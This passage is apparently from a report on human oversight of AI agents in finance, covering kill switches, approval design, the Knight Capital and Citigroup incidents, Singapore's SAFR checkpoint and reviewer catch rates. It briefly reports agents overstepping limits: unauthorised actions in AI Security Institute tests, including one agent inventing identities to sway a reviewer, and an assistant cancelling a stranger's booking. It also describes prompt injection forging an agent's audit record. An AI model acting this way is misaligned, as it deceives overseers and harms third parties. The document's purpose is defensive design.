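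Even those few crises are a limited guide to the next one. They share broad causes, such as heavy borrowing and a rush for safe assets when trouble starts, but differ in their details. Authorities guard against the dangers they know about, so new crises tend to come from somewhere else. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) gives the example of 2008, when supervisors realised only afterwards that the crisis had spread mainly through risky mortgages packaged into complex securities.

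The outcome of a crisis also depends on how banks and governments react, and they may not know how they will react until the crisis happens. No dataset can contain those reactions in advance. People come to trust AI because it performs well in ordinary times, and they give it more important work. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result "wrong-way risk", because AI is least reliable when the stakes are highest.

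Good results on past crises may not show that a model can handle new ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three models a holding of 300 shares and a series of alarming news items. One item was based on a false report that hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. With the original name in the message, Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of decisions and often identified the hoax. When the researchers changed only that name, it sold in 96%. A bank that tested the model on the real event would have measured its memory more than its judgement. GPT-5.6 Luna held the shares in 98% of decisions on the altered message and a similar report, usually because the news needed confirmation.

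The argument about crises applies most directly to trading and to managing a bank's cash, but it affects payments too. If a supplier's bank is about to fail, the next payment may still have a familiar supplier, account and amount, and so get a low distance score. The company therefore needs a separate trigger for market conditions. Building one is more feasible than predicting a crisis because, as Danielsson notes, stress is easy to observe once it begins, for example in banks' funding costs and market volatility.

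Such a trigger will still give many false alarms. Suppose a warning system detected 80% of crisis years and gave a false alarm in 10% of other years. With one crisis year in 43, only about one in six of its alarms would be correct. Danielsson adds that low thresholds can make firms sell at the same moment, which worsens the fall. A stress trigger should therefore stop an agent from taking new risks and alert a human, but not make the agent sell automatically.

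### How people do in new conditions

This argument doesn't show that people would do better. Human supervisors missed the dangers before 2008. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) say only that AI has no inherent advantage over human supervisors in preventing crises.

People may do worse than AI agents in some respects, such as resisting herding, in which investors follow the crowd instead of their own information. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with AI agents. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals in the original study. This is good evidence against the idea that people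 are naturally more independent. However, Hansen and Lee could also induce the agents to herd by changing the setting, and no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress.

Evidence from hedge funds is older and weaker. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017) found in *Man vs. machine* that funds run by fixed rules and funds run by people performed similarly between 1996 and 2014. The period includes the 2008 crisis, but a 19-year average is poor evidence of how the funds performed in the worst weeks, and most of those rules were much simpler than today's agents.

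A more serious objection to calling in a human is that they may respond too slowly. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours, and think relying on human decisions for official rescues could make matters worse. They suggest that central banks set up some emergency lending that starts automatically. Firms can also lose money by reacting slowly. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse, one of the slowest to react, lost $5.5 billion.

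People have an advantage over AI models even when they are no wiser or faster, because they differ more from one another. Danielsson expects most firms to end up with the same few AI models, which would misread a new situation in the same way and all sell at once. Among human decision-makers, some are likely to buy when others sell. This benefits the whole market more than the firm that pays for the human, so supervisors have a reason to require human involvement even where a firm would not choose it.

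How much the delay matters depends on what the agent does. The example company can hold an unusual supplier payment for an afternoon with little harm, even in a crisis. A bank whose agent manages its cash may not be able to wait that long, so it has to decide in advance what the agent may do until a human responds.

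## Choosing how and how fast the human intervenes

Once a firm has decided which actions go to a human, it must decide what happens until the human responds. The example company can hold a supplier payment for an afternoon, while a trading firm may have only seconds. The table compares five forms of intervention by how long each takes.

| Form | Time it needs | What it can prevent | Where it fails |
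|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Until one person has reviewed the action, often hours | The wrong action itself | The approver is away, or approves without looking |
| Dual authorisation | Until the slower of two people has reviewed it | Errors that one person misses, and fraud by a single employee | The second person relies on the first |
| Veto window | A fixed delay, such as four hours | A wrong action that someone notices in time | Nobody looks before the delay ends |
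| Automatic pause with human restart | Seconds to stop, then as long as the human needs | Most of a run of wrong actions | The limit is too high, or staff restart the agent without finding the cause |
| Kill switch | As long as someone takes to notice and act, often minutes | Whatever the agent would have done next | Nobody notices, or nobody feels entitled to use it |

Prior approval and dual authorisation can stop the first wrong action, so they suit large or unusual transactions. A pause or a kill switch is usually used after some damage has occurred, to limit further damage. A firm will normally need both kinds of control, because an agent can very quickly make small payments that don't require approval.

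Dual authorisation adds more delay than one might expect. If two approvers each answer within an hour 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, both answer within the hour only 81% of the time. Allowing any two of four such approvers to authorise the decision raises this to 99.6%. The agent should not count as one of the two approvers. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment.

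Under a veto window, a payment that nobody reviews goes out, whereas under prior approval it is held. If the example agent's reviewers got to only half of the payments before the window closed, they would stop 35% of the errors instead of 70%. A veto window is therefore a poor substitute for mandatory intervention, but it works well for payments just below the materiality threshold, where a reviewer can skim the day's list and open the few that look odd.

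The person with the veto can also be someone outside the firm. Before a supplier's new bank account takes effect, the company could, as well as phoning, write to the supplier's old address and wait three days for an objection. Any such waiting period should count only working hours. Otherwise, a fraudster could make the request on a Friday evening, and a 24-hour period would end before anyone was back at work.

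### A fault that sends out €20,000 a minute

Suppose the example agent develops a fault and starts sending €20,000 a minute to the wrong accounts, in payments too small to need approval. All figures here are illustrative. If a person takes 15 minutes to react, the agent will have sent €300,000. An automatic pause at €50,000 stops it after two and a half minutes. If 40% of the money is never recovered, the permanent loss is €120,000 in the first case and €20,000 in the second.

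This assumes that the pause counts only the wrong payments. In practice it has to count all payments, because software that could identify the wrong ones would block them. The agent's ordinary payments below €10,000 come to €11.7 million a month, or about €1,200 a minute over 20 working days of eight hours. A limit of €50,000 a day would therefore stop a correctly working agent every morning after about 40 minutes. A limit of €50,000 in any ten minutes is about four times the normal flow, so it would rarely stop a correctly working agent unless the company pays its invoices in batches. It would stop the faulty agent in just under two minutes, since the ordinary payments also count towards the limit.

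A slower fault could stay under the limit of €50,000 in ten minutes. If the agent sent €3,000 a minute to wrong accounts, it would lose €1.44 million over an eight-hour day without triggering the pause. An additional limit of €120,000 in any hour would stop this fault after about 40 minutes. The pause therefore needs limits over several periods, like the company's other cumulative limits.

Limits on an agent also need to cover more than payments. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial firm's agent was reconciling accounts when it repeatedly tried to process a corrupted value, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The agent ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. A cap on the number of attempts would have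 caught the problem within minutes, while a cap on supplier payments would have missed it.

### Knight Capital and the case for stopping first

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had people watching its systems on 1 August 2012 and still lost more than $460 million. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The software did not use AI, but it acted faster than people could respond, as an AI agent can.

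Knight used a program on eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician installed an update on seven of the servers and missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When trading opened, some new orders activated the old code. Knight had earlier moved the function that signaled to this code that an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades and ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

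Staff had several chances to notice the problem. Between 8:01 and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the market opened, senior employees could see a large position building in one account, but their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders.

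The limit on that account was $2 million. Knight's positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but had not connected one to that account.

Knight's technical staff made matters worse by trying to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the update from the seven servers that had it, and those servers then began to run the old code too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

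The example agent shows why such guidance should favour stopping early. Suppose an employee sees something odd and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the €20,000-a-minute fault is real. Checking will take ten minutes. Leaving the agent on meanwhile would lose the company an average of €8,000 that it could never recover, while stopping it would delay about ten supplier payments. Anyone who monitors the agent should therefore be able to stop it without asking a manager, and should not be blamed if the alarm proves false. Restarting it can require someone more senior who knows what went wrong.

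A kill switch should also block the agent at the payment system, for example by cancelling its access, because a faulty agent may not respond to a command to stop.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London broker did receive warnings and clicked past them. On 2 May 2022 the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that the trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a basket worth $444 billion.

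The trader checked the value before continuing. But a price feed had failed, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which stop an order and which the trader can't override. These removed orders worth $248 billion. The rest were soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the order proceed. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks with one click, then clicked "OK" on a window showing the remaining total of about $196 billion.

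Once those orders reached Citigroup's trading software, automatic controls rejected or suspended most of them, but 42 orders worth $24.6 billion remained active. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of almost £62 million.

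The trader was the first person to notice the error, eleven minutes after sending the order, when a risk screen showed the wrong position. Cancelling the order took several attempts and about three more minutes. The 15-minute reaction time in the example agent's fault is therefore not especially slow, even for someone already at the right desk.

Most of Citigroup's hard blocks checked each share separately. Its London desk had no hard block for the basket as a whole, though its New York desk had had one since 2013. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, almost 70 times what the London trader meant to sell, but the mistaken basket was 111 times that limit. The FCA concluded that a block of this kind in London would have prevented the incident. A hard limit can evidently be high enough never to block ordinary orders and still stop the worst mistakes. The example company could, for instance,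 refuse any payment over €2 million, whoever had approved it, and require a separate procedure for the rare genuine payment above that amount.

One of the soft warnings did concern the total, but the price feed had failed, so it showed only that the figure could not be found. A control that lacks the data it needs should stop the action, because otherwise it is weakest when other systems are also failing.

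Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. It raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the incident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders. Anyone who relaxes a limit in an emergency should set a date for the change to expire.

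### Soft blocks work badly on agents

A soft block is a warning that a human trader can override, and it relies on the trader to stop and think. An AI agent treats the warning as one more piece of text while completing its task, and may decide to carry on. Soft blocks should therefore become hard blocks for agents, so that only a human can lift them.

As with payment limits, the system that carries out the action has to enforce the block. SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* warns of brokers whose order limits appear only as on-screen suggestions, which an agent connecting directly to the broker's computers would never see. It also describes a case in Melbourne in which a man asked a personal AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person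 ahead of him and could not restore it.

An agent may also try to influence the human who can lift the block. SC Media reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs disclosed by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. Approvers should be able to check the agent's account of an action against records the agent cannot edit.

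### What trading rules already require

Securities regulators dealt with much of this before AI agents arrived. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to US markets. They must have controls reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm as a whole over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders of the wrong price or size, judged singly or over a short period;
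- apparent duplicates.

The broker must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule relies on limits that stop orders automatically. Knight broke the rule partly by using a monitoring tool that showed positions building up but could not stop further orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

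British rules on algorithmic trading similarly require trading systems to have appropriate thresholds and limits and to prevent erroneous orders. Firms must test and monitor the systems fully. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. Following an order through all the systems might have exposed the gaps between their controls.

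Neither set of rules governs a company paying its suppliers, but the company can apply ideas from both. The SEC wanted the last check just before orders left for the market, because Knight's earlier checks came before the stage where the fault arose. For the example agent, the equivalent place is the payment system, after the agent has finished all its work.

### A checkpoint at the moment of action

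Singapore's SAFR framework (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) places a check of this kind before every action an agent proposes. MAS, the financial supervisor, published it with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. An IMF note on agents in payments divides the process into forming an intention, authorising it and settling the payment. SAFR covers authorisation, where fixed rules can constrain an agent whose reasoning is hard to predict.

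Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* (2026) sets out the parts of the framework. For a proposed payment of €18,000 to a haulier, they would work like this:

1. The agent submits a "governance envelope", a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here it would include the invoice, the order and the delivery record.
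2. The checkpoint confirms the agent's identity against a register. If the agent is not on it, nothing else happens.
3. The checkpoint retrieves the rules that apply from a "controls repository", which holds the firm's policies, legal requirements and the agent's mandate.
4. A "disposition engine" tests the payment against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
5. An audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

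The four outcomes are deny, escalate, auto-execute and observe. The haulier's payment is below the company's €21,400 threshold, so if nothing else is unusual, the engine auto-executes it. The engine would escalate a €40,000 payment to a human. If nobody had confirmed the haulier's bank account since the details last changed, it would deny the payment. "Observe" lets an action proceed but flags it for monitoring, which might suit small payments in the first week after a software update. Because it doesn't stop the action, it is the wrong outcome for anything the company could not afford to lose.

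*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) bases the choice of outcome on how reversible the action is, the amount, the effect on customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is new or abnormal. A firm still has to set its own values for each of these. The log also records how long each stage took, so the firm could measure how long its reviewers take to answer.

The framework has a weakness at its first step because the agent writes the envelope. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges this problem. An attacker who plants instructions in a document could make the agent produce a false but consistent record. Boksic, whose company sells software for recording traffic between systems, recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of what the agent did. The recommendation serves the company's interest, but it is sensible. A forged delivery note would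 still pass this comparison if the agent had really read it, so the checkpoint should look up deliveries in the warehouse's own records.

Firms can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. They can build agents that produce an envelope before each action, or place a gateway between existing agents and other systems to intercept what the agents send. The gateway is probably harder to evade, since an agent cannot bypass it by failing to produce an envelope. But it works only if the agent has no other route to the payment system.

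Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. They include routine payments and cash management within set mandates, document reviews in wealth management, and drafting material for clients. The last two are much easier tests than payments because staff can correct a draft before anyone relies on it. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) repeats the efficiency and speed gains MAS describes, but gives no figures for how many wrong actions the checkpoint stopped or how many correct ones it delayed. The examples show that firms can apply the framework to real work, but not whether it reduces losses.

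SAFR is also not regulatory guidance. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR sets no supervisory expectations and does not indicate what future guidance will contain. Adopting SAFR is not enough for a bank in Singapore to satisfy the MAS guidelines, and the bank can choose a different design without breaking them.

### When nobody answers

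An escalation achieves little if nobody receives it. Boksic quotes the SAFR white paper's criticism that escalation today is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors.

Citigroup's incident shows how this happens in a large firm with several monitoring teams. The team that normally watched orders from the firm's own traders was on scheduled leave. Eight minutes before the order, it had handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. While the market was falling, its staff phoned other desks and searched the news to find out why. A third team's system had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

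Each request for approval therefore needs a named person on duty, a deadline, and a second person who receives the request if the deadline passes. If three people are each reachable 80% of the time, all three are unreachable only 0.8% of the time, provided their absences are unrelated. The chance is higher on a public holiday, such as 2 May 2022 in Britain, because people tend to be away at the same time.

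The firm must also decide what happens if the last person does not answer. For most payments, the default should be not to pay. A supplier who waits an extra week for €50,000 could charge about €96 in interest at 10% a year, which is trivial compared with the risk of sending the money to a thief. Other actions need different defaults, as in these examples.

| Action awaiting a human | What happens if nobody answers |
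|---|---|
| Supplier payment above the threshold | The payment stays on hold and the request goes to a deputy |
| Change to a supplier's bank details | The request expires and the old details remain |
| Refusal of a loan | No refusal goes out, and the bank tells the applicant about the delay |
| New trading position | The agent drops the trade, because the price has probably changed |
| Transfer to meet a margin call | The transfer goes ahead if it is within limits a human approved earlier |

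The agent's behavior while it waits also matters. JPMorgan Chase (2026), in its response to the FSB's consultation, recommends that firms assess whether an agent can avoid retrying repeatedly when something fails. It wants agents, where appropriate, to be able to pause, return to a known safe state, hand the work to a person or another process, or end the task without losing data. The bank is still building these controls, so they are a design aim more than a proven method. For the example agent, a safe state might mean matching invoices to orders but sending no payments. The requests should also expire, because an approval given on Monday may no longer make sense on Thursday if the supplier has since cancelled the invoice.

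### When waiting does the damage

The margin call in the table is the clearest case where holding an action can be worse than taking it. An investor who borrows from a broker to buy shares must leave cash or securities with the broker as collateral. If the shares fall, the broker asks for more, often within hours. If the investor does not provide it, the broker may sell the investor's shares, usually at a bad time.

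Suppose an agent manages a fund's cash and prepares a €2 million transfer to meet such a call by 4 p.m. The transfer is far above any threshold, so it waits for a human, who is on a plane. The fund misses the deadline, the broker sells its shares in a falling market, and it loses €300,000. If the agent has the same error rate, unrecovered share and catch rate as the example agent, reviewing the transfer would have saved the fund an average of €1,120. The review therefore does more harm than good if its chance of making the fund miss the deadline is more than about 1 in 270. These figures are illustrative, but the two losses differ so much that moderately different figures would lead to the same conclusion.

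The fund can have a human approve urgent transfers in advance. For example, a manager could authorise transfers of up to €5 million a day to the broker's confirmed account, provided that the fund's own records show a margin call for the same amount. The agent can then meet a genuine call at once, while a false demand that names another account still goes to a human. The fund should not exempt transfers from review just because they are urgent, since fraudsters also claim that payment is urgent. The manager should also arrange for someone to be on duty when markets are turbulent and calls are most likely.

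Holding only one of two linked actions can also cause a loss. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

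The limit had worked as intended on each order, but the staff's screen did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, so in trying to help, they released one without knowing about the other. An agent that trades in pairs, for example by buying a share and selling a future to offset the risk, needs a checkpoint that holds or releases both trades together. An automatic pause can also stop the agent between the two trades, leaving the firm with a risk it never intended to take. Someone then has to decide quickly whether to make the second trade or reverse the first.

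## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The example company's €21,400 threshold assumes that reviewers stop 70% of the wrong payments they see. The 70% is illustrative, and researchers have measured much lower catch rates among people supervising agents. A reviewer who approves almost everything can cost as much as a good one and delay payments just as long.

Human reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough, and partly because of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. But attentive reviewers also miss errors when they have too little time or when the screen doesn't show what is wrong.

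### Experiments with people supervising agents

The largest test comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

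The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone approving payments from their employer's account. But these commands were clearly dangerous, while a wrong payment often looks normal. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it supported the company's decision to replace most approvals with an automated check. Low stakes can't easily explain the fall during the session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved fastest.

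Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested subtler errors. They gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that an automatic check caught in two, and had a fault that the check missed in two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. In the tasks where the check missed the fault, 71 results were usable, and participants fixed the fault in 28 of them (39%).

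Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault. A company therefore can't find missed errors by asking reviewers how sure they are, just as it can't rely on an agent's stated confidence.

Skill in the task seemed to help. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this carries over to payments, a company should choose reviewers who know purchasing over those who know AI.

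Seeing an obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The example agent is right 499 times out of 500, so this alertness would usually wear off long before the next error.

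Neither experiment involved payments. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, which leaves a gap between research and practice.

### What users do outside the laboratory

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Although some of these users may have wanted a different approach, people evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command.

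Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

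Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible. Supervising this way may suit programming, where people can undo many mistakes, but it suits payments less well because an interruption may come after the money has gone. The data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study covers one provider, the approval and interruption figures come from a product used mainly for software, and Claude itself classified the reasons.

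### Professionals who receive advice from a model

Research on lending mostly concerns people who get a recommendation and make the decision themselves. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or job and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task.

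About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned that relying on the biased one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were as likely to follow an AI that ignored gender as one that favoured men. Without AI, they had favoured women. The first AI removed this preference, and the second led them to discriminate against women. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, contrasts the study with the intuition that human oversight can check biased AI.

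But the participants also often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People who can't tell good advice from bad may reject some of the good and accept some of the bad. Telling payment reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore make them hold more correct payments as well as more wrong ones.

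The experiment had stakes of only a few euros and compared pairs of applicants, whereas a bank usually decides on one loan at a time. Its results are still similar to those in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019). Green and Chen asked 732 people recruited online to estimate the chance of default on 40 real loans each. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people without help scored 0.757, people who saw a model's prediction 0.802, and the model alone 0.823. People could not reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own.

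Results from working lenders are more favourable to human judgement. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 firms that sold goods on credit and used a scoring service to decide how much to lend each customer. A random half received a slider for adjusting the recommended credit limits. Their customers later had better payment records than the other firms' customers, but the overall reduction in credit risk came only from customers that were private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence.

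The lenders may have known things about these companies that the model did not. *Technology is changing lending*, a response to the study, questions this explanation because the extra adjustments mostly concerned newer clients, whom the lenders had known for less time. Later evidence gives the explanation some support. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to put into numbers. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

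*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that automated underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but human performance fell on risky and complex ones. Complexity alone, though a common reason to send a case to a person, is therefore a weak one. A better reason is that the person can find out something the agent doesn't know, for example by phoning the supplier.

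### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. This shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 in decision tasks.

Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one study, AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but together they reached 69%. When the same researchers asked people to classify birds, AI scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

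Their update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Among the 171 results that included AI working alone, humans and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, but the overall result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier analysis.

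A simple accuracy score counts every mistake equally, so a lower score alone doesn't justify removing a firm's reviewers. Suppose the example company's reviewers check all 10,000 payments, stop 14 of the 20 wrong ones and mistakenly hold 100 correct ones. Accuracy falls from 99.8% to 98.9%. On the illustrative figures, stopping the 14 payments saves an average of €27,000, while sorting out the 100 mistaken holds at €50 each costs €5,000, so the company is better off despite the lower accuracy, leaving aside the cost of the reviews.

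In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be why. Still, the result favours having the agent match invoices to orders while a person confirms bank accounts, instead of having both look at the same invoice.

### Three approvers and one wrong assumption

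In August 2020, almost two years before its mistaken sale of European shares, Citigroup made a much larger error even though three people were checking the payment. Its bank, Citibank, meant to pay the lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon about $7.8 million in interest and keep about $894 million of loan principal in an internal account, but it sent them the principal as well.

Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* describes the bank's "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it and an approver reviews it last. According to Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, the software sent every payment outside the bank unless someone overrode that default. BTW Media reports that all three employees believed they could override it by selecting one field, but the instructions required three. The final warning did not state the total or that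 principal would leave the bank.

Three independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together miss only 2.7%. But Citibank's three reviewers shared a belief about how the software worked, so the second and third added almost no protection. Looking harder at the same screen would probably not have helped. A line showing that the bank was about to send out roughly $900 million, instead of the expected $7.8 million, might well have alerted any of them.

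Citibank discovered the error the next day and recovered about $385 million, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022). A court at first let other lenders keep what they had received. That ruling would have cost the bank $500 million, but it did not stand, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

### A screen that showed the wrong transaction

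Citibank's screen left out important facts, but employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit saw false information when attackers working for North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from it in February 2025. The attackers had broken into Safe{Wallet}, the service Bybit used to approve transfers, and changed the code of its web page. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recounts that when employees went to sign a routine transfer, the page showed the intended destination, although the money would go to the attackers.

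The signers also had separate hardware devices that held their keys, but according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without checking its full details on those devices. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page.

In *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits recommends a second check that doesn't depend on the first. Signers would run a verification program on a separate, secure computer. The program calculates a code from the transaction, and the signers compare it with the code shown on the hardware device. If someone has changed the transaction, the codes should not match.

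For supplier payments, the reviewer's screen should take the account number from the file the bank will receive and compare it with the last account number a human confirmed. Software can make that comparison more reliably than a tired employee.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Too many requests

The obvious response to approval fatigue is to show people fewer requests. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have let through, so having them review the commands it allowed would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still recommends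 human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People freed from routine approvals can answer larger questions. In the courier example, one person would check the agent's reading of the contract instead of approving 300 bonuses. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that reviewers might pay more attention to this kind of check, though nobody has tested whether people catch more errors in plans. Shorter shifts may also help if fatigue explains the fall in refusals from 17% to 5%.

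#### Automation bias

Reviewers can form their own view before seeing the machine's. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who made an estimate and then revised it after seeing the model's prediction scored 0.813, compared with 0.802 for those who saw the prediction from the start. The gain is small, and it doesn't show that people caught more of the model's errors. For the largest payments, a company could have the reviewer enter the expected account and amount from the order and supplier records before seeing what the agent proposed.

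Showing reviewers less detail may also help. In a randomised experiment by Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions with a coarse version of an AI risk score than with the precise score or no score. Perhaps a coarse score gives people more reason to use their own knowledge.

AI explanations have a mixed record. They did not improve performance in Green and Chen's experiment, and the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. That may mean explanations help people use good advice, which is different from helping them notice bad advice. An agent can also give a convincing reason for a wrong decision.

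#### No independent information

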